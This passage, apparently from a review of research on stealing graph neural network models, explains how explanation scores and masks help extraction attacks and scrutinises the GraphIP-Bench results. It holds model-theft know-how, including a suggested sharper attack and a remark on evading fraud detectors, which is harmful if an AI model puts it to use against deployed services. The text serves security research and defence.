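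log( 1 + exp( E(j) − E(i) ) )

If the surrogate scores atom i at 0.3 and atom j at 0.5, the loss is 0.80. Raising i's score to 1.0 lowers the loss to 0.47. The attack compares ranks because different explanation methods produce scores on different scales.

EGSteal also uses the scores to create extra training examples by removing some of the least important atoms or changing their bonds. It assumes the victim model's prediction would stay the same. This uses no queries, but the assumption can fail, as with the altered graphs in the previous section.

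The next table compares EGSteal with the same kind of attack without explanations. The victim and surrogate models are GINs. Rank agreement is the share of atom pairs that both models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so unrelated rankings score about 0%.

| Dataset | Fidelity without explanations | Fidelity with explanations | Rank agreement without | Rank agreement with |
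|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 76.2% | 87.8% | 15.2% | 42.4% |
| NCI109 | 74.4% | 86.0% | 12.9% | 35.6% |
| AIDS | 87.7% | 93.3% | 35.6% | 62.9% |
| Mutagenicity | 80.7% | 88.8% | 22.5% | 45.0% |

Explanations raised fidelity by 6 to 12 points when the attacker queried 30% of the molecules they held, or about 490 on NCI1. Ma and colleagues also varied this share from 10% to 50%, about 160 to 820 molecules on NCI1, and measured the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive molecule above a random negative one. EGSteal was ahead at every budget, but its lead shrank as the number of queries grew, presumably because the extra labels gave the surrogate some of the same information as the explanations. At 30% on NCI1, explanations raised the AUC from 74.1% to 80.7%, close to the victim's 81.7%.

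The gains were much smaller when the victim was a GCN. Fidelity rose by 0.5 points on NCI1, 0.6 on AIDS and 1.6 on Mutagenicity, even though rank agreement on NCI1 rose from 10.7% to 37.0%. A surrogate can learn to rank atoms more like the victim without predicting much more like it, so high rank agreement alone is weak evidence of a faithful copy.

### The kind of explanation matters

The results in the table are close to a best case, because the attacker and the service both used Graph-CAM. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the service's explanation method, so they tested four other methods. On NCI109, fidelity rose by 11.0 points with Grad-CAM, a close relative of Graph-CAM, but by only 3.4 points with GNNExplainer and 3.6 with PGExplainer, two widely used methods that search for the most important part of a graph. On AIDS, the last two methods lowered fidelity by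 more than a point.

Graph-CAM scores also reveal something that EGSteal doesn't use. In Ma and colleagues' version, the model averages the atoms' embeddings before classifying the molecule. The average of the importance scores is therefore exactly the predicted class's score before softmax:

class score = (1/n) · Σ over v of E(v)

A service that hides its class scores but returns unrounded Graph-CAM scores still reveals one class score and each atom's contribution to it. An attacker could train on these numbers, which might copy the victim model more closely than training on ranks.

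### When the attacker has different molecules

Ma and colleagues also tested attackers whose molecules came from a different source than the victim's training data. They trained the victim on NCI109, queried it with molecules from NCI109, NCI1 or AIDS, and tested every surrogate on the same NCI109 molecules. By maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of structural difference, NCI1 was very close to NCI109 (0.016) and AIDS was much further away (0.343).

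EGSteal outperformed the attack without explanations in both cases, but the mismatch removed most of its surrogate's agreement with the victim's explanations. With AIDS molecules, rank agreement was 6.7% for EGSteal and −0.8% for the attack without explanations. With NCI109 molecules, the figures were 35.6% and 12.9%. Leaving ties aside, EGSteal's surrogate put about 53% of atom pairs in the victim's order when trained on AIDS and 68% when trained on NCI109. Chance would give 50%.

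It is unclear how much of this drop comes from the molecules themselves. The measure of difference uses only structure, such as the number of bonds per atom, and ignores the atoms' elements. The datasets also encode atoms as lists of 37 or 38 numbers. Ma and colleagues added a zero to the shorter lists to match the lengths, but a given position may still stand for different elements in different datasets. If so, the victim model may have processed carbon as another element, making the queries stranger than real AIDS molecules would have been.

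### Labels with a yes-or-no mask

A service could also mark each node or edge as important or not, without scores. Nimase, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Subgraph Explanations Be Weaponized to Steal Graph Neural Networks?*, consider this the least that a provider could return under transparency rules. Their attack, XSTEAL, looks for pairs of nearly identical graphs that the victim classifies differently:

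1. The attacker removes one edge at a time from each graph and checks whether the label changes. This step needs no explanations.
2. For the remaining graphs, the attacker makes random changes and estimates how strongly each edge pushes the label towards changing. The mask limits this search to edges in or near the important part.
3. The attacker flips the most influential edges until the label changes, then trains the surrogate on all the pairs.

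In Nimase and colleagues' example of an 18-atom molecule, the mask reduces the candidate edges from 153 to 40, so one round of the second step takes about 400 queries instead of 1,530.

The largest gain was on Tox21, a set of molecules tested for toxicity. With a GCN victim and masks from PGExplainer, fidelity was 92.9%, compared with 60.7% for a surrogate trained on randomly chosen molecules. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 molecules, so the 32-point gain would amount to about nine molecules. On NCI1, the gain was at most 1.7 points.

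Class balance may also explain much of the gain. Every pair contains one graph from each class, while most Tox21 molecules belong to the same class. The test set contains equal numbers from both. In a preliminary test, surrogates trained on random molecules scored 50.0%, the same as a model that always predicts one class. Surrogates trained on the same number of molecules from pairs scored 89.3%. A random sample with equal classes would have been a fairer comparison.

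Nimase and colleagues also matched training sets by size rather than by the number of queries used. In the preliminary test on Tox21, changing a single edge altered the label for only 69 of 1,634 molecules. A connected molecule with 18 atoms has at least 17 bonds, so testing every bond in the other 1,565 molecules would take more than 26,000 queries if they all had about 18 atoms. The 69 molecules and their altered versions provide 138 training examples, and an attacker who chose molecules at random could get that many with 138 queries.

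It is also unclear whether the masks improve the surrogate, though they clearly save queries. Adding the second and third steps raised average fidelity from 85.2% to 92.7%, but these steps combine the mask with a more thorough search. A version without masks was so slow that it hadn't finished after a week.

Masks seem to be of little use as training data. When Nimase and colleagues reduced EGSteal to its extra training examples, because a mask has no scores to rank, it often did worse than training on random graphs without explanations. (They count five of eight datasets with GNNExplainer, but their own results show four, and six with PGExplainer.)

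### What this means for transparency

Nimase and colleagues say the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law will require more services to explain their predictions. The experiments suggest that an owner can explain a prediction while revealing less than EGSteal received. For example, a rejected loan applicant needs the main reasons for the bank's decision, not an unrounded score for every node in the graph.

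For some models, however, even a mask poses a more direct risk. A fraudster can use it to see which of their links led a detector to flag them, then change those links and try again without copying the model.

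## Do these differences survive when attacks are run under the same conditions?

Zhao and colleagues built GraphIP-Bench to compare attacks under the same conditions. They ran twelve attacks on ten graphs, with five query budgets and four data-access settings, and repeated the runs with three random seeds.

### Twelve attacks and one default victim

Six of the attacks are Attacks 0 to 5 by Wu and colleagues. The others are DeFazio and Ramesh's attack, CEGA, the edge-adding attack by Guan and colleagues, and three versions of StealGNN. One StealGNN version learns from class probabilities. The other two learn from predicted classes, one of which trains a pair of surrogates and penalises disagreement between them. No attack in the benchmark uses embeddings or explanations.

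By default, the victim and surrogate models are both GCNs with 16 hidden neurons. This match helps the attacker. Zhao and colleagues found that a mismatch lowers fidelity but doesn't prevent theft.

Each attack runs with real features and edges, with features only, with edges only, and with neither.

### What the budget multiplies

The query budgets are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 times a base number, but Zhao and colleagues describe that base inconsistently in their benchmark. In one place, they call the budget a fraction of the test set. They also place 300 queries on Coauthor CS between 0.05× and 0.10×, which implies a base of 3,000 to 6,000, fewer than the network's 18,333 nodes. Elsewhere, they list 13,752 queries at 1.00× on Computers, which is every node in that network. The example code for LabRAI's *PyGIP*, the library that contains the attacks, uses 0.25 as a "sampling ratio",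 which could mean a fraction of either the test set or all nodes.

| Budget on Cora | If the base is the test set | If the base is all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05× | 50 queries | 135 queries |
| 0.25× | 250 queries | 677 queries |
| 1.00× | 1,000 queries | 2,708 queries |

If the query budget is measured as a fraction of all nodes, an attacker querying real nodes at 1.00× gets the victim's answer for every test node, and the surrogate can memorise those answers. That would contradict the benchmark's rule that query and test nodes never overlap. Results at 0.25× are safer to compare, because memorisation could affect at most about a quarter of the test nodes.

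### What more queries buy

Zhao and colleagues report that most attacks gain little beyond 0.25× or 0.5×. This is truer of accuracy than of fidelity, as Attack-0 on Citeseer shows:

| Budget | 0.05× | 0.10× | 0.25× | 0.50× | 1.00× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.4% | 62.4% | 69.0% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Fidelity | 62.9% | 69.9% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

After 0.25×, accuracy rises by only one point, but the share of papers on which the two models disagree falls from 17.2% to 10.0%. Continuing past that point is therefore mainly useful to an attacker who wants to study the victim's mistakes, not just obtain a working classifier.

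StealGNN with predicted classes shows the same split between fidelity and accuracy more sharply on Coauthor CS. Between the smallest and largest budgets, its fidelity rose from 89.6% to 100.0% while its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.4%, the average accuracy of an undefended victim. The surrogate became less accurate as it learned the victim's mistakes. However, perfect agreement in all three runs is surprising for an attack that supposedly has no access to real nodes.

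At 0.25×, the best attack exceeded 90% fidelity on six of the ten graphs. Computers was the hardest:

| Attack on Computers | 0.05× | 0.25× | 1.00× | Standard deviation at 1.00× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 | 51.0% | 67.0% | 80.5% | 4.6 |
| Attack-1 | 41.5% | 46.2% | 56.3% | 12.6 |
| Attack-2 | 51.0% | 65.2% | 68.3% | 8.0 |
| Attack-3 | 53.8% | 67.6% | 79.5% | 5.2 |
| Attack-4 | 38.4% | 63.6% | 83.7% | 4.3 |
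| Attack-5 | 61.3% | 66.5% | 76.3% | 4.2 |
| DeFazio and Ramesh | 35.5% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 11.8 |
| CEGA | 36.0% | 43.4% | 54.1% | 33.4 |
| Guan and colleagues | 64.5% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 44.8 |
| StealGNN, probabilities | 67.5% | 60.3% | 55.8% | 28.2 |
| StealGNN, classes | 43.9% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 20.5 |
| StealGNN, two surrogates | 72.9% | 72.9% | 82.1% | 2.8 |

Fidelity kept rising after 0.25× for several attacks here, by 13.5 points for Attack-0 and 20 for Attack-4. CEGA did poorly, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the network's density. Each product has 37 links on average, which they say hurts a method that favours well-connected nodes.

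### Removing features or edges

The next table shows average fidelity over all five budgets and the seven graphs in the original protocol (the three small citation networks, the two Coauthor networks and the two product networks).

| Attack | Features and edges | Features only | Edges only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 | 83.8% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 19.6% |
| Attack-1 | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 19.0% |
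| Attack-2 | 74.7% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Attack-3 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 21.6% |
| Attack-4 | 78.5% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 16.2% |
| Attack-5 | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.0% | 20.2% |
| DeFazio and Ramesh | 63.8% | 64.2% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CEGA | 83.1% | 82.7% | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Guan and colleagues | 76.7% | 77.4% | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| StealGNN, probabilities | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| StealGNN, classes | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
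| StealGNN, two surrogates | 89.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, removing either features or edges barely weakened the attack, but in Wu and colleagues' 2022 experiments, an attacker without features lost 9 to 25 points of fidelity. Zhao and colleagues think their attack held up because the victim's answers matter more to the surrogate than the remaining input. But Wu and colleagues' attackers also trained on the victim's answers and still lost fidelity.

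More likely, the benchmark didn't actually withhold the data. Attack-1 uses features and ignores edges, so it should have no usable data when given only edges. Yet its accuracy on Cora at the five budgets was 52.7%, 63.5%, 81.5%, 80.8% and 82.3%, whether it was given both, only features or only edges. Removing all 1,433 features should have changed these figures at least slightly. Two settings control the share of real features and edges that an attack receives, and for Attack-1 they seem to matter only when both are zero.

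Comparing different attacks avoids this problem because Attack-2 is designed to work without features. The figures below show fidelity at 0.25× with real features and edges available.

| Graph | Attack-0 (features and edges) | Attack-1 (features) | Attack-2 (edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 82.8% | 64.7% | 74.4% |
| Pubmed | 90.6% | 81.9% | 91.3% |
| Coauthor CS | 91.2% | 76.9% | 73.0% |
| Coauthor Physics | 92.5% | 15.3% | 69.0% |
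| Photo | 95.4% | 42.0% | 93.3% |
| Computers | 67.0% | 46.2% | 65.2% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 77.1% | 81.7% | 52.8% |
| RomanEmpire | 77.0% | 68.7% | 47.8% |

Attack-2, which works without features, scores 8 to 29 points below Attack-0 on five of these eight graphs and roughly matches it on Pubmed, Photo and Computers. Lacking features therefore still lowers the score on most graphs, but not on Pubmed, where the gap was 16 points in the 2022 experiments.

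The benchmark is less informative about missing edges, because its version of Attack-1 gives odd results. At the smallest budget on Coauthor Physics, its surrogate put every researcher in the same class and was 3.5% accurate. As the budget grew, accuracy rose to 10.1%, 17.2%, 44.0% and 79.5%. The attacker may have received answers sorted by class, and so seen some classes only at large budgets. A random sample would include every common class much sooner.

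### Why some attacks collapse without data

Without features or edges, Attacks 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5 fell to about 20% fidelity because they cannot replace missing data. StealGNN, which generates its own graphs, was unaffected.

The collapsed surrogates are not merely poor copies. Attack-1's surrogate was 14.4% accurate on Cora at every budget, with an F1 score of 3.6%. F1 combines two shares for each class: how many of the nodes assigned to the class belong there, and how many of the class's nodes the model finds. The benchmark averages this score over all classes. A model that always predicts one class, which makes up a share p of the test nodes, scores

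F1 = (1/C) · 2p/(1 + p)

where C is the number of classes. With p = 0.144 and C = 7, this gives exactly 3.6%. On Pubmed, where Attack-1 was 41.3% accurate, the formula gives 19.5%, again the reported figure.

A GCN trained on blank data would behave this way. If every feature is zero and no node has a link, the model has identical input for every node and assigns them all the same class. The collapse is therefore little evidence of how hard it is to steal a model without data. An attacker could avoid it, for example, by submitting random features.

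Other results in the same column are harder to explain. Attack-2 uses only edges, so without them it has no way to connect a queried paper with an unqueried one. Yet at the largest budget on Cora, it reached 94.8% both with and without real data. Results for CEGA, which chooses among real nodes, hardly changed either. Zhao and colleagues suggest that CEGA adapts to a synthetic graph, but both attacks may still have been using real data.

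Results on the three graphs that Zhao and colleagues added later support this suspicion. No attack collapsed without data on OGB-Arxiv, RomanEmpire or AmazonRatings. On RomanEmpire, Attack-0's fidelity at 0.25× was 77.0% with features and edges and 76.0% with neither. At 1.00×, Attacks 1, 3, 4 and 5 all reached 77.4% without data, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and had identical results with features only and with edges only. This suggests that all four trained the same surrogate on the same real data.

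This also affects the benchmark's summary over all ten graphs, in which Attacks 0, 3, 4 and 5 keep 42% to 53% of their fidelity without data. Attack-0 averages about 46%, but it keeps about 23% on the seven original graphs and nearly 100% on the three later ones.

The benchmark may understate how many answers StealGNN needs. At the smallest budget, the version that receives class probabilities beat CEGA on all seven original graphs, although CEGA's attacker had the real network. On Cora, StealGNN reached 82.2% with at most 135 queries by the benchmark's count, while an untrained generator in the original StealGNN experiments used far more answers to reach 81.8%. The benchmark lists "unique queries" for StealGNN, so it may count an invented node once even if the attacker queries many changed versions of it. The results show that the data-free attacks can copy these victims, but they don't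 establish that these attacks need no more answers than the others.

### Homophily

An attack that relies on homophily may fail on graphs with little of it. The table sorts the graphs by homophily, measured as the share of edges that join two nodes of the same class. The fidelity values are for attacks run at 0.25× with features and edges.

| Graph | Homophily | Links per node | Classes | Attack-5 | CEGA | DeFazio and Ramesh | StealGNN, two surrogates |
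|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor Physics | 93% | 14.4 | 5 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 96.8% |
| Photo | 83% | 32.1 | 8 | 95.0% | 91.4% | 48.0% | 91.8% |
| Cora | 81% | 3.9 | 7 | 88.3% | 91.5% | 67.4% | 88.4% |
| Coauthor CS | 81% | 8.9 | 15 | 91.1% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| Pubmed | 80% | 4.5 | 3 | 89.3% | 92.6% | 69.5% | 94.8% |
| Computers | 78% | 36.8 | 10 | 66.5% | 43.4% | 26.9% | 72.9% |
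| Citeseer | 74% | 2.8 | 6 | 83.0% | 83.2% | 54.5% | 87.7% |
| OGB-Arxiv | 70% | 7.9 | 40 | 77.2% | 77.4% | 26.2% | 77.7% |
| AmazonRatings | 45% | 8.6 | 5 | 94.7% | 89.1% | 68.7% | 94.6% |
| RomanEmpire | 29% | 3.9 | 18 | 76.7% | 73.4% | 21.9% | 75.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models trained on graphs with low homophily are systematically harder to steal. RomanEmpire, a network built from Wikipedia text, fits this pattern, but AmazonRatings, a product network, was among the easiest. They suggest that AmazonRatings is a special case because its classes are ratings from 1 to 5, so neighbours in different classes may still have similar ratings. The number of classes may also matter. OGB-Arxiv has 40 classes and much higher homophily than RomanEmpire, yet the strongest attacks reached only about 75% to 82% on it.

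DeFazio and Ramesh's attack fell to 21.9% on RomanEmpire, about 50 points below the strongest attacks. It gives a whole neighbourhood features typical of one class, a pattern that would be rare in a victim's RomanEmpire training data. But low homophily can't be the only cause, because the attack did almost as badly on Computers and OGB-Arxiv and reached 68.7% on AmazonRatings. Graph density may explain its failure on Computers and Photo, where neighbours outside the attacker's control have more influence.

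Low homophily does seem to hurt Attack-2, which spreads the victim's answers along links. With the smallest budget on RomanEmpire, it reached only 27.0%.

### Class probabilities and predicted classes

The StealGNN versions allow a comparison of exposed outputs. The averages below cover Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the two Coauthor networks, but not Computers and Photo, where the version that uses predicted classes often failed to train.

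| StealGNN version | 0.05× | 0.25× | 1.00× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 88.8% | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| Predicted classes | 85.9% | 91.3% | 96.7% |
| Predicted classes, two surrogates | 87.3% | 92.5% | 95.4% |

Probabilities gave higher fidelity than predicted classes at the smallest query budget, by 1.5 to 2.9 points, but lower fidelity at the largest. Because the attacker can always read the predicted class from the probabilities, the reversal must come from training rather than missing information. A surrogate trained on probabilities, like one trained on embeddings, also has to match differences that don't affect the class. An attacker who receives probabilities could train on them while answers are few, then switch to the predicted classes as more arrive.

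In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues had the victim return only the predicted class to all twelve attacks. Fidelity stayed within about 5 points of its usual level. Rounding the probabilities to two bits, or four possible values, reduced fidelity more, by another 5 to 15 points for Attack-2 and StealGNN on most graphs. This can happen because coarse rounding can hide which class is most probable. If the four values are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 become ⅓, ⅓ and 0, and the attacker can't tell which of the first two classes had the higher probability.

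### Weak victims and too few runs

High fidelity means little if the victim model is inaccurate. On Computers, the default victim's accuracy was 44.6%, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points, while a GCN with 128 hidden neurons reached 75.2%. On RomanEmpire, the default victim reached 42.8%, compared with 77.5% for a larger GraphSAGE model. An owner would presumably deploy the better model, which may be harder to copy.

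Guan and colleagues' attack on Computers is an extreme case. At 0.10×, its surrogates agreed with their victims on an average of 67.9% of products but classified only 1.1% correctly. Two runs at 100% fidelity and one at about 4% fit the average agreement and its standard deviation of 45.4 points, a more extreme split than the earlier rough estimate. In the two runs at 100%, the victim therefore misclassified nearly every product, and the surrogate copied a model that had failed to train.

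These can't be the same victims that Attack-0 faced. Attack-0's surrogates were 60.4% accurate at that budget and agreed with their victims on 67.3% of products. Allowing for the small spread between those runs, each victim must have been right on at least 17% of products. So the benchmark used different victims for different attacks, at least on Computers.

Three runs are also too few when some of them fail completely. StealGNN with predicted classes had the same fidelity on Computers, 28.4%, at four different budgets. Zhao and colleagues investigated and found that all three surrogates had predicted a single class each time. They then repeated the experiment with ten seeds:

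| Budget | Fidelity, three runs | Fidelity, ten runs | Failed runs out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05× | 43.9% | 47.2% | 3 |
| 0.10× | 28.4% | 50.7% | 3 |
| 0.25× | 28.4% | 48.2% | 4 |
| 0.50× | 28.4% | 44.3% | 5 |
| 1.00× | 28.4% | 44.1% | 6 |

At four of the five budgets, the average from three runs was 16 to 22 points lower than the average from ten. Many of the differences between attacks on the Computers dataset are smaller than this gap.

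### Are these still the original attacks?

Zhao and colleagues rewrote the attacks for a common protocol and compared their results on Cora with the published ones. Their version of Attack-2 reached 94.8%, compared with 80.9% in the published results, and their version of Guan and colleagues' attack reached 62.0%, compared with 72.1%. Zhao and colleagues accept gaps of up to about 14 points because budgets and data splits differ. But Attack-0 and Attack-2 were only 8.7 points apart on Cora in the original study, so a result within this tolerance doesn't show that a rewritten attack preserves such differences.

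The check is even weaker for StealGNN. The published figures for the two versions that learn from predicted classes come from attacks that queried with real graphs, while the comparison figure for the version that uses class probabilities comes from a baseline that queried with random graphs.

Attack-3 has changed in a more basic way. The original by Wu and colleagues is a zero-query baseline, but the benchmark version's fidelity on Cora rises from 71.2% to 92.7% as the query budget grows. The benchmark version therefore probably learns from the victim's answers, although its final accuracy is almost the same as in the original study. If so, the benchmark has no zero-query baseline, and its fidelity figures don't show how much of each copy came from the victim.

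### Computing costs

The attacks differ more clearly in computing time than in fidelity. The table gives the total time and fidelity for one run of each attack at the largest budget on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Attack | Cora: minutes | Cora: fidelity | Physics: minutes | Physics: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 | 0.7 | 92.4% | 1.4 | 94.2% |
| Attack-4 | 0.8 | 89.5% | 6.5 | 97.8% |
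| DeFazio and Ramesh | 2.4 | 68.2% | 4.9 | 90.2% |
| CEGA | 1.1 | 93.7% | 2.2 | 96.8% |
| StealGNN, two surrogates | 1.5 | 92.7% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| Guan and colleagues | 90.3 | 88.5% | 976 | 74.3% |

Most attacks take one to three minutes. Guan and colleagues' attack is by far the slowest because of its edge model. On the Physics dataset, it took about 700 times as long as Attack-0 and scored 20 points lower.

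StealGNN's running time is nearly the same on Cora and Physics, although Physics has almost thirteen times as many nodes. The StealGNN versions use roughly 1 to 5 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 0.05 to 0.15 for Attack-0 and CEGA. Either amount fits on an ordinary graphics card, so collecting data and paying for queries would probably cost more than the computing for every attack except Guan and colleagues'.
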